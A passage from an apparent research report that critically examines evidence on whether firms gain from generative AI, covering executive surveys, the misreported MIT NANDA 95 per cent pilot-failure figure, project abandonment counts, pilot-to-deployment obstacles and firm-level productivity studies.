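The 32 per cent figure does not measure how much money vendors lost. One small feature counts the same as a company-wide system, and some respondents may have decided against products they would never have bought. The survey question also covered new purchases, so the result is consistent with the low attrition Salesforce reported in 2026. A firm can build its next tool itself and still renew the contract for the system that holds its customer records.

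### The more favourable surveys

Some surveys from the second half of 2026 are much more positive. Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), a press release from October, reports that AI had sped up decision-making and execution at 81 per cent of companies surveyed. The underlying Deloitte survey, *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, covered 3,500 senior leaders, only 25 per cent of whom were deeply transforming their business.

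It is much easier for AI to speed up work than to raise profit. A committee that gets its briefing a day earlier may decide a day earlier, with no effect on sales or costs. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, finance executives at large firms expected AI to improve the speed and accuracy of decisions by 3.1 per cent in 2026, but revenue by only 1.8 per cent.

The sample may also matter. For an earlier edition, based on interviews in August and September 2025, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders to learn how organisations "on the leading edge of AI" were adopting it. If the later edition also looked for leading firms, its 81 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

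Deloitte Canada (2026) published an even more favourable result in July. Ninety per cent of senior leaders reported positive effects on productivity over the previous 12 months, whereas 89 per cent saw none in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. Tools improved between the two surveys, but surely not enough to explain the difference.

A more likely reason is that the groups counted different things as productivity. A leader whose team writes reports faster can truthfully report both a positive effect and no change in the volume of sales per employee. Deloitte Canada also found that leaders judged returns most often by productivity and cost savings, and less often by revenue growth. So although 88 per cent were confident that they could measure the return on AI, many may have been measuring time saved.

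Executives are less positive when asked directly about financial returns, even in surveys run by consultants. Deloitte's *AI ROI* reports a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, most of whom said a typical AI project took two to four years to reach a satisfactory return. Only 6 per cent reported payback in under a year, whereas firms usually expect technology to pay for itself in seven to 12 months. Computing's *AI yet to deliver promised profits for most firms, Deloitte finds* mentions a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which more than half of chief executives reported no financial benefit from AI.

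In September 2026, Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* described a survey of 205 executives in China. Almost half said returns had fallen short of expectations, and many could not clearly calculate their returns. Returns can still be good if they fall short of high expectations.

Deloitte and PwC, like McKinsey, advise companies on AI, which could bias their surveys in either direction. Good results encourage firms to invest in AI, but disappointing results can also bring in business from firms that want consultants to explain what went wrong.

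### Why forecasts exceed experience

Executives in the four countries forecast an average gain of 1.4 per cent, almost five times what they had seen in the previous three years. Yet 60 per cent of them forecast no impact, while 25 per cent forecast a small gain and 12 per cent a gain of more than 5 per cent. Because the researchers counted each gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, that 12 per cent of executives account for well over half of the average. American executives forecast 2.3 per cent, British ones 1.9 per cent, and German and Australian ones 0.9 per cent.

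Little of the expected improvement can come from new adopters, since firms expected the share using AI to rise only from 69 to 75 per cent. Executives must be counting on better tools, heavier use or delayed returns from past spending, as in the J-curve. All three are plausible, and coding agents did improve a great deal in 2026, after these executives had answered. The executives may also just be repeating the optimism around them.

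Firms have a good record on other forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues found that predictions of sales and employment by firms in their panels closely matched what happened a year later. Firms can also predict their own use of AI reasonably well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9 per cent of American firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that about that share were using it by the end of June. TechInformed describes a study of the Census data in which use at first fell short of firms' expectations, then exceeded them, and came close to them by late 2025.

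Forecasts of what AI will do have a worse record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 per cent reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39 per cent.

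Executives could overestimate job cuts without overestimating productivity, because a firm can use the time saved to grow instead of cutting staff. But executives have years of practice at predicting sales, with regular feedback, and almost none at predicting the effects of a technology that changes every few months. American workers expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9 per cent over three years, while American executives expected 2.3 per cent. The workers also expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent, while the executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2 per cent.

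Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their questions twice a year from 2026. If the forecast is right, the share of executives reporting no impact should fall from 89 per cent towards 60 per cent by the end of 2028, and should be declining steadily well before then.

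## Pilot counts: how many trials become full deployments

A firm that sees no effect from AI may have piloted many tools and kept none. The best-known figure, that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots fail, comes from a small 2025 study. The study's own data don't support that figure, since about a quarter of the organisations that piloted a specialised AI tool reported success with one. Other counts suggest that firms abandon between a quarter and a half of their AI projects, though each count measures something slightly different.

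### What the NANDA study counted

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) comes from NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report draws on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. It separates general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, from tools that a firm builds or buys for a particular task.

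| Share of organisations that had | General-purpose assistants | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 5 per cent is a share of all organisations, most of which never piloted a task-specific tool. Of those that did, 25 per cent succeeded (five of every 20), compared with 80 per cent (40 of every 50) for general-purpose assistants. Copilot, the best-known AI feature in an existing product, belongs to the general-purpose group. Other AI features may belong to the less successful group, whose full label is "embedded or task-specific".

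Even the 25 per cent is a share of organisations rather than pilots. The interviewers asked each firm how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many it had deployed at scale. The totals would give a success rate for pilots, but the report doesn't include them.

Challapally and colleagues use 95 per cent, or the matching 5 per cent, to describe three different results. They write that 95 per cent of organisations get "zero return", that 5 per cent of integrated pilots extract millions in value, and that 5 per cent of custom tools reach production. These can't be treated as one finding. Suppose 20 firms run five pilots each, and only one pilot succeeds, saving its firm $200,000. Then 95 per cent of the firms have no return, 99 per cent of the pilots have failed, and no pilot has extracted millions.

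Another pair of figures is even harder to reconcile with the 5 per cent. Tools developed with outside partners reportedly reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 per cent, which would mean that at least a third of all projects reached deployment. The figures may be each approach's share of the successful projects rather than success rates. The table that repeats them is headed "% of Deployments", and its two figures add up to 99, close to the 100 expected of shares.

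### How it became a failure rate for all pilots

Fortune brought the study to a wide audience on 18 August 2025, under the headline that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, wrote that only about 5 per cent of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is yet another measure. She also wrote that the sample was 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, more than twice the numbers in the report.

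Few readers could have noticed the mistake. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that the report was not publicly available when the story spread, and the link led to a form for requesting a copy. He blames journalists for the wrong headline but notes that the report itself refers to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", so the mistake did not begin with Fortune.

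Descriptions of the figure and the study behind it kept changing as others repeated them. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) described the figure as the share of pilots that never reach production. Costa's *The Deployment Wall* (2026) still gave the sample size Fortune had reported. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a paper on how firms should evaluate AI, described the study as covering roughly 300 deployments, although these came from public announcements, which were only one of the study's three sources.

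### How much of the finding survives

Nobody outside the project can reproduce the 95 per cent failure rate. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, complains in LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) that the report never shows how the figure was derived. If the 5 per cent success rate comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. Three out of 52 would have a confidence interval of about 1 to 16 per cent. The 25 per cent success rate among organisations that ran a pilot would be based on about ten organisations.

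The report also defines success in two ways. One definition requires that users or executives have noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The other requires that a tool has moved beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets, and the researchers assessed its return six months after the pilot. A tool in routine use that only breaks even could meet the second definition but not the first.

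Six months is also short, because large firms in the study took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. A successful tool could still have been spreading through the company when the researchers assessed it. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the success rate.

Their explanation for the failures favours their own work. They argue that AI tools stall because they don't learn or remember, recommend agents that do, and name NANDA among the technologies that will decide which vendors succeed. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing agent technology or trying to sell it. The only reviewer named in the report is one of those four. These interests don't make the interviews false, but the obstacle participants rated highest was unwillingness to adopt new tools, which better memory would not obviously fix.

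Wiblin concludes that the study is too weak for us to learn anything new about AI from it. That seems slightly harsh, because the study is reasonable evidence that few of these organisations credited a specialised tool with a large gain by mid-2025, when they were using much weaker models than those of late 2026. The far larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues is consistent with this. But the smaller study is nearly useless for estimating how often pilots fail.

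### Other counts and their denominators

S&P Global, a financial data company, has asked about abandoned AI projects every year. Its *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) covers the late-2024 survey of 1,006 respondents in North America and Europe. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) and S&P Global (2026) report results from the next edition. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published its own count in *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*. Deloitte asked leaders how many of their pilots had reached production.

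| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Firms | 42% had abandoned most AI projects before production |
| S&P Global, late 2024 | The average firm's proofs of concept | 46% abandoned |
| Gartner, apparently to the end of 2025 | Generative AI projects | At least 50% abandoned after proof of concept |
| Deloitte, August to September 2025 | Organisations | 25% had moved at least 40% of pilots into production |
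| De Lima and colleagues and S&P Global, 2026 edition | AI projects from the past year | 37% live and delivering value, 26% terminated |

The share of firms that abandon most of their trials can differ greatly from the share of all trials that are abandoned. Suppose four small firms each run five trials and abandon four, while a large firm runs 80 and abandons 16. Then 80 per cent of the firms have abandoned most of their trials, and the average abandonment rate per firm is 68 per cent, but only 32 of the 100 trials have been abandoned.

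Deloitte found that a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40 per cent of their AI pilots into production. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) misreported this as a quarter of pilots. From Deloitte's finding alone, the average share moved per organisation could be anywhere from 10 to almost 55 per cent. Pilots that are still running also count as not having moved.

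S&P Global's 42 per cent attracted attention because the figure had been 17 per cent a year earlier. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) dated the jump to 2025, but the two surveys took place in late 2023 and late 2024. Among organisations investing in AI, the share using generative AI in at least some departments rose from 41 to 60 per cent over that period, so firms weren't retreating from AI. They were apparently trying more projects, keeping more and dropping more.

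The 2026 edition covers a different set of projects, so it can't show whether abandonment has fallen since. In that edition, 37 per cent of projects were live, 26 per cent had been terminated, and the other 37 per cent were somewhere in between. Of the projects that had reached an outcome, about three in five were live. That is far above 5 per cent, although the respondents decided for themselves what counted as delivering value.

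### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner (2024) predicted that firms would abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. It later put the actual share at 50 per cent or more, which fits the forecast, as would any share of 30 per cent or more. Gartner mentions an analysis of hundreds of projects but doesn't explain how it chose them. It also repeats the forecast's four causes almost word for word (poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear value), so it is hard to tell how much of the explanation comes from new evidence.

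Gartner (2025) has since predicted that firms will cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027. The announcement includes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, but the poll didn't cover cancellations. Gartner based the prediction partly on the inability of models at the time to pursue complex business goals on their own, an argument that has become much weaker since June 2025. The forecast could still come true because of high costs and unclear benefits. It is also compatible with rapid growth in use, such as the rise that Tinkoff and colleagues found in the share of large organisations scaling agents, because a firm can scale one agent while cancelling others.

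### How much abandonment is healthy

The purpose of a pilot is to find out whether a tool is worth having, so some should end in a "no". How many a firm can afford depends on their cost:

break-even success rate = cost of one trial / net value of one success

Suppose a trial costs $10,000 and a successful tool is worth $400,000 after the cost of rolling it out. The break-even success rate is 2.5 per cent, so a firm that runs 100 trials and abandons 95 of them spends $1 million and gains $2 million. But if each project costs $5 million and a success is worth $15 million, the firm needs to succeed one time in three to break even. Gartner put the cost of generative AI deployments at $5 million to $20 million in 2024, depending on the approach. At those prices, a firm with a 95 per cent failure rate would lose heavily.

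arnon.dk's *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide"* makes a related point about small technical experiments. A team that spends two weeks testing a new kind of database and decides against it has learned what it wanted to know, yet a count of pilots that reach production would record a failure. The writer works for a vendor and has an interest in making AI projects look successful, but the point is sound. The trade news site Channel Dive reports similar advice to technology chiefs, that a good pilot may take several attempts and that starting over is better than paying for a project that doesn't deliver.

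A very low rate of abandonment may mean that a firm tests only what it has already decided to buy, or that nobody is willing to stop a weak project. Late failures also cost more than early ones. In S&P Global's 2026 results for energy companies and utilities, 34 per cent of projects had ended, including 9 per cent that the firms had shut down after deployment.

Comparisons with ordinary IT projects are shaky. The website stateofai.pages.dev credits the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, with an estimate that 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects, which would therefore be about 40 per cent. However, RAND's 2024 study consisted of 65 expert interviews, which can help to explain why projects fail but can't measure how often, so the 80 per cent must rest on something else. If ordinary IT projects do fail 40 per cent of the time, the 46 per cent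 in S&P Global's survey is not much worse, especially since the survey asked about proofs of concept, which are meant to test whether an idea works.

### From a good pilot to routine use

The experts RAND interviewed mostly blamed organisational causes, according to Costa's summary. Several of these appear only once a tool leaves the pilot.

Pilots can overstate how well a tool will do in full deployment, partly because they often rely on volunteers, as the trial at Britain's Department for Business and Trade did. If 40 of 50 volunteers use an assistant regularly, a manager might expect 800 regular users after buying 1,000 seats. But if the other 950 employees are half as likely to use it regularly, there will be only 420. Organisers also tend to pick tasks that suit the tool, and specialists are on hand to catch its errors.

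Pilots also usually run on better data than full deployments do. A tool that answers questions about contracts may work well on 200 files that someone has checked, then do badly on a live archive full of old drafts and duplicates. Among energy companies and utilities that had trouble getting access to data, 15 per cent told S&P Global that the problem had halted an AI project or led to its failure.

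Live use also requires connections that a pilot doesn't need. An assistant that answers personnel questions must identify the user so that it shows salary records only to people allowed to see them. Costa, who leads AI deployments at the technology services firm HCLTech, lists six common obstacles: access rights, data, security, governance, change management and cost. His list comes mainly from his own experience, and his employer sells help with these problems. But security concerns also came up in S&P Global's interviews, where a manager at a large retailer described "more due diligence than we've probably ever done on anything" before switching on generative AI.

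AI features in existing products avoid some of this work, because the product already has the customer firm's log-ins, permissions and files. That may partly explain why, in the NANDA study, Copilot-style assistants got past the pilot stage so much more often than task-specific tools. But passing the pilot stage may mean only that the firm bought the seats, and many paid seats see little use.

Running costs can keep a pilot from becoming a full deployment even when the tool works. If an agent costs $4 per user per day, a pilot with 50 people costs $200 a day, which a department can absorb. For 5,000 people the bill is $20,000 a day, or $5 million over 250 working days. Someone then has to justify the total, and the average employee may gain less than the pilot's volunteers did. The News International cites a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM and Oxford Economics in early 2026,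 in which 85 per cent could not see their AI spending in real time.

Often no one is clearly responsible for providing that justification. One team may handle the software, another the data and a third compliance, while nobody is responsible for whether customers get their refunds sooner. A pilot can then continue for years without anyone deciding to expand it or end it. Even when someone is responsible for the result, the firm may need to redesign the work around the tool, and a short trial rarely includes that kind of complementary investment.

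Staff may also prefer a different tool from the one their employer bought. A lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but that she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it until she got what she wanted. The firm's tool would count as a failed deployment, even though the lawyer was using AI.

### Passing a demonstration and passing an audit

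Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much harder it is to meet the standards of live use than to give a good demonstration. He tested four models, each set up in three ways, on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and checking whether accounts balance. This made 72 combinations, and he ran each case three times.

A combination passed as a demonstration if it got one case right once. To pass for live use, it had to be at least 99 per cent accurate across all cases and give the same answer each time. Any passages it cited had to exist, and any confidence it stated had to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed as demonstrations and 32 met the standard for live use. Of the 25 that passed only as demonstrations, 22 were not accurate enough, and the other three were accurate enough but failed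 because their answers changed from run to run.

Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep remaining errors below 1 per cent. With a plain tool, the person would have to check all of it, because nothing indicated which answers were doubtful. When the tool had to include sources and a confidence level, the share fell to 49 per cent, though errors stayed below 1 per cent in only 17 of 20 tests.

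Whether an AI tool is worth using can depend on how much of its output people have to check. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and checking the AI's version takes eight. A reviewer who checks everything saves two minutes per task, while one who can safely skip half the checks saves an average of six. A pilot that records only how often the tool is right would not show this difference.

Ahuja set the standards himself, and more tools would pass looser ones. But most of his documents were artificial and tidier than real ones, so the gap could be wider in practice. On the two tasks that used real company filings, no combination met every applicable standard.

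### How errors compound

Agents have an additional problem, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is

chance of success = rⁿ

where r is the reliability of each step and n is the number of steps.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
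| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

An agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each step of a ten-step task would make a mistake in about four out of ten live tasks. A firm that tests each step separately might miss this and consider the agent ready. Raising reliability to 99 per cent per step cuts the failure rate from 40 to 10 per cent, so a modest improvement in the model can make a failed pilot succeed. A pilot that failed in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about how a 2026 model would perform on the same task.

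The formula underestimates reliability if someone corrects mistakes along the way. A check that fixes four out of five errors at each step raises the reliability of that step from 95 to 99 per cent. The agent can try to check itself, but in Ahuja's experiment, having the tool review its own work did not detectably improve accuracy and more than doubled the time taken. Firms mostly rely on people instead. *EnterpriseVal* cites a survey of 306 practitioners who run agents in live use, most of whom let an agent take only a few steps before a person intervenes. This limits the damage from errors, but the work again has to wait for human review.

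Costa applies similar arithmetic to organisations. In his model, a project has to pass six stages, from choosing a model to producing value, and some projects drop out at each. If 60 per cent pass each stage, fewer than 5 per cent pass all six. Costa says the model reproduces the survival rate in the NANDA study, but he describes the rates for each stage as illustrative, and suitable rates could reproduce any result. The model therefore offers a possible explanation for a low survival rate, but it does not confirm that the rate is 5 per cent.

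### A tool that spread

The customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied is one of the best-documented tools to go beyond a small trial. The company using it extended it to its agents in stages and avoided many of the usual obstacles. It already had past conversations to train the model on. Each suggestion was a single step that a person could check before the customer saw it, so errors had little chance to compound. Managers could use existing counts of resolved issues to see whether the tool was helping during the rollout. The agents' job stayed much the same, so the company did not have to reorganise a department first.

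## Company accounts and official records: whether adopters perform better

If deployments as successful as that customer support assistant were common, firms that use AI should by now be outperforming firms that don't. Researchers have looked for this difference in annual filings, company accounts and payroll records. A study of large American companies found higher profit margins where AI was most deeply integrated, but no gain in revenue per employee. Danish payroll records show no effect on pay or hours, while a European study found a 4 per cent gain in labour productivity. None of these studies isolates the effect of AI features in office software.

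### Better firms adopt first

A simple comparison of adopters with other firms mostly shows what kind of firm adopts. In data from Chatterji and colleagues, for example, listed American companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were far larger than the rest, a difference that ChatGPT cannot have caused. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that Danish employers with twice the productivity of others were 4.7 percentage points more likely to encourage their staff to use chatbots. Kristina McElheran, who has studied AI in American startups, told MIT Sloan that adopters tend to be firms that "have other things going for them".

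Researchers also have to decide who counts as an adopter. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* searches the payment records of 4.6 million firms for purchases of more than 500 AI tools. This is more reliable than asking a manager, but it misses free tools. It would presumably also miss an assistant added to an email program the firm already paid for, so it counts some firms that use AI as non-adopters.

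### What fixed effects remove and what they leave

The usual remedy for selection is to compare each firm with its own past. Economists do this with an equation like the following:

Yᵢₜ = γᵢ + δₜ + βAᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the outcome for firm i in year t, such as the logarithm of sales per employee. The firm fixed effect, γ, covers everything about the firm that stays the same, such as its industry or a famous brand. The year fixed effect, δ, covers whatever affected all firms that year, such as a recession. A shows whether the firm had adopted AI, and β is the difference in the outcome associated with adoption. ε is everything else that affects the outcome.

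Suppose a firm that adopted AI in 2024 had sales of $400,000 per employee in 2022 and $428,000 in 2025, while a firm that never adopted it went from $300,000 to $315,000. The adopter was 36 per cent ahead in 2025, but it was already 33 per cent ahead in 2022, before adopting AI. Its sales per employee grew by 7 per cent and the other firm's by 5 per cent, so the estimate of β is the difference, about 2 per cent.

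Even those 2 points may have nothing to do with AI. If the adopter got a new chief executive in 2024 who bought AI tools and also closed a loss-making division, the estimated effect of AI includes the gain from closing the division. The firm may also have had a good year first and used the profits to buy AI. Researchers can reduce these problems by using the previous year's adoption, or by comparing firms only with others in the same sector and year, but neither step removes the effect of changes specific to one firm.

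### Scoring the annual filings of the S&P 500

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, applied this method to the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's annual filing from 1 to 5 for how far AI had entered its business. They chose these filings to separate adoption from hype, because US law forbids materially false statements in them.

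| Score | All firms, 2022 | All firms, 2025 | Technology firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (deep integration) | 3.1% | 11.4% | 50.0% |
| 4 (used in production) | 1.8% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| 3 (pilot phase) | 21.9% | 45.2% | 27.6% |
| 2 (exploration) | 8.2% | 15.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 (no mention) | 65.0% | 18.1% | 5.3% |

The share of firms with a 4 or 5 rose from 5 to 21 per cent in three years. Technology companies make up about two-thirds of the firms with a 5, but less than half of those with a 4 or 5. Among firms outside technology and finance, the paper's conclusion puts deep adoption at 5.7 per cent in 2025, up from 1 per cent in 2022. This figure covers a different group of firms from the 11.4 per cent, so the two don't conflict.

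The published shares are not fully consistent. For a score of 4, they are 12 per cent in technology, 19 per cent in finance and 11 per cent elsewhere, but 10 per cent overall, which is impossible if the three groups cover all firms. The broad trend is too strong for this to matter much, but small differences between groups deserve little weight.

Across industries, the score has a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's adoption rates and 0.87 with spending on AI through the payments company Ramp. These correlations show only that the score ranks industries sensibly, and some individual firms' scores look odd. Netflix, whose recommendations run on machine learning, scores 1 in every year, as does Apple. The payments company Fiserv wrote in its 2024 filing that it was already using AI for customer service and against fraud, but it received a 3, the score for pilots. The 21 per cent figure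 may therefore underestimate the share of firms with AI in live use.

A high score can also come from selling to AI companies. Amphenol, which makes electronic connectors, scored 1 until 2023, then 4, then 5, probably because data centres were buying its products. Nvidia, which makes the chips that run many AI models, scores 5 throughout. Profits at such firms would rise with the AI boom even if their own staff used no AI tools.

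Other counts of large companies differ because they measure different things. According to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026), Morgan Stanley found that a quarter of companies cited quantifiable benefits from AI. Goldman Sachs found that 70 per cent of S&P 500 firms were talking about AI and about half discussed it in connection with productivity, but only 10 per cent noted an impact in specific uses.

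### The J-curve in profit margins

Yu and colleagues report that profits at firms outside the technology sector follow a J-curve, dipping and then rising, much as the theory of hidden investment predicts for productivity. The table compares these firms at each score with the same firms at a score of 1, after removing firm and year effects. The 95 per cent margins of error come from the paper's standard errors.

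| Score | Net profit margin, percentage points | Same, compared within sector and year | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.7 (± 3.1) | −1.6 (± 3.1) | −4.1% (± 2.7) |
| 3 | −2.7 (± 2.5) | −1.7 (± 2.7) | −4.3% (± 2.4) |
| 4 | +2.4 (± 5.5) | +3.2 (± 5.7) | −1.2% (± 4.9) |
| 5 | +12.6 (± 8.2) | +15.0 (± 8.8) | −0.1% (± 7.4) |

The evidence for the dip in profits is weak. The dip is statistically significant only at a score of 3, and not when firms are compared with others in their own sector. The rise at a score of 5 is suspiciously large, though the evidence for it looks much stronger. The typical firm that doesn't mention AI has a net margin of about 11 per cent, so a gain of 12.6 points would more than double that margin.

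Only 19 non-technology firms ever reached a score of 5, so one unusual firm can shift their average considerably. Yu and colleagues list a margin of −854 per cent for one firm that scored 3. They don't name it, but the figure matches that of the drug company Moderna in 2019, when it lost $514 million on revenue of $60 million. Moderna scored 3 from 2018 to 2020 and 5 in 2021, when its Covid-19 vaccine brought its margin to 66 per cent. It has since returned to making losses, but they are much smaller relative to revenue than in 2019.

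Firm fixed effects can't remove this, because the change happened within one firm. If one of the 19 firms improved its margin by 240 percentage points and the others not at all, the average improvement would be 12.6 points. Moderna alone could therefore account for much of the J-curve, both the dip at 3 and the rise at 5. Rerunning the analysis without Moderna would show whether it does. Yu and colleagues ran a similar check for market value and found that two firms, Align Technology and Paycom, accounted for an odd result.

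Technology firms show no clear dip. Their margins were about 5 points higher at a score of 5 than at 1, or 2.6 points higher when compared within the same sector and year. This result is more believable, but technology is also the sector where a high score is most likely to mean that a company sells AI.

Revenue per employee shows no gain at any score. Yu and colleagues describe this as no association with productivity, but firms' revenue per employee was about 4 per cent lower when they scored 2 or 3 than when they scored 1. Adopting AI may have caused the drop, but firms may also start to write about AI when their sales are weakening, or they may have been hiring ahead of growth. The researchers themselves suggest that staff may not use the tools much, that bottlenecks elsewhere hold back output, and that firms are slow to adjust their headcount.

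Yu and colleagues stress that all of these results are correlations. They also deliberately measured AI built into a company's processes rather than the kind of product most office workers have encountered, so a firm could buy a Copilot seat for every employee and still get a low score.

### Danish payroll records

A cleaner comparison is possible in Denmark, because its statistics office can link a worker's survey answers to their payslip. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, looking at how each group's earnings and hours had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences,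 uses the same logic as the example with two firms.

By December 2024, the estimated differences in earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the margins of error rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire, dismiss or pay workers differently from other workplaces. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI fared worse in Denmark, as they had in the United States, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not cause this.

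This evidence is stronger than most for two reasons. Before ChatGPT, workers who later became users had been on similar paths to those who did not. More productive firms were more inclined to encourage chatbot use, but firms' measured characteristics explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so otherwise similar employers often made different choices.

The study doesn't test productivity, however. When Humlum and Vestergaard did their analysis, the Danish register of company finances only went up to 2022, so they looked at pay instead. A productivity gain can easily fail to show up in pay. If a chatbot raises a worker's output by 3 per cent and the employer passes on a third of the benefit in wages, the worker's earnings rise by 1 per cent, which is well within the range that the study can't rule out.

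In their survey, about 85 per cent of users said they had spent the saved time on other tasks. Fewer than 10 per cent reported longer breaks or more leisure, though people may be reluctant to admit to those. AI had created some of the other tasks. Checking AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35 per cent of the new AI-related work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring what their students did with AI. Work like that doesn't help an employer sell more, even if it fills the time that the chatbot saved.

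Employer support clearly increased chatbot use. Where employers did nothing, 41 per cent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had tried one, 28 per cent used one daily, and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Even at these workplaces, earnings and hours did not change measurably.

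Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people switched to affect the average. People usually take a new job partly because it pays better, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

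The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, is sometimes cited separately but uses the same two surveys. Both versions cover chatbots from 2023 and 2024, most of them standalone products rather than features of older software.

### Studies that find gains

The strongest evidence that adopters perform better comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026), which matched survey answers with accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It estimates that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 per cent in the short run, with no loss of jobs. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and investment in software, data and training increased them.

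To deal with selection, the researchers gave each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, rather than using its own decision to adopt. If 40 per cent of American machinery makers used AI and 20 per cent of American food producers did, to take invented numbers, a European machinery maker would count as more exposed to AI than a European food producer, whether or not either had adopted it. An energetic new manager at one European firm can't affect the American rate, so this removes a problem that fixed effects leave. But the method works only if American adoption has no link with European productivity except through AI. If machinery makers on both continents were also gaining from cheaper cloud computing, the estimated effect of AI would include some of that gain.

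Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4 per cent to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment or software. The firms had to pay for that capital, so their profits may have risen by much less. Capital deepening seems to matter less for subscriptions to AI features. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that it accounts for only about 15 per cent of the near-term productivity growth that American finance executives attribute to AI, and Yu and colleagues found no link between AI scores and capital spending. The 4 per cent estimate covers AI in general, so the European firms may have been using more capital-intensive AI than an assistant in a word processor.

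Industries that use more AI have also had faster productivity growth in recent years, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States, according to a working paper by Jonas Jessen and co-authors. The link is statistically significant, unlike the one Syverson found, but the researchers don't claim that AI caused the faster growth.

Much of the evidence for a delayed gain concerns older technology. In 2025, McElheran and co-authors reported a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, among American manufacturers, using data on industrial AI from before ChatGPT. A 2024 study by Tania Babina and co-authors, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, linked investment in AI to faster growth and more product innovation. That study covers the machine learning of the 2010s, when a firm typically had to hire specialists and train a model on its own data.

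Such a firm had made a large complementary investment before it got any result, so its experience is a poor guide to what happens when an office switches on a drafting assistant. The S&P 500 study combines both kinds of technology. Its search terms range from "random forests", a statistical method from around 2000, to "AI chatbot", so a bank's fraud model from 2018 and a coding agent from 2025 can contribute to the same score.

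A firm can also grow faster without becoming more productive. If it uses AI to launch a popular product, it may sell 20 per cent more and hire 20 per cent more people, which leaves sales per employee unchanged. Yu and colleagues' numbers are consistent with this, since firms employed roughly 20 to 40 per cent more people at a score of 5 than at 1. The researchers think it more likely that big firms adopt AI than that AI makes firms big.

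### What accounts cannot show

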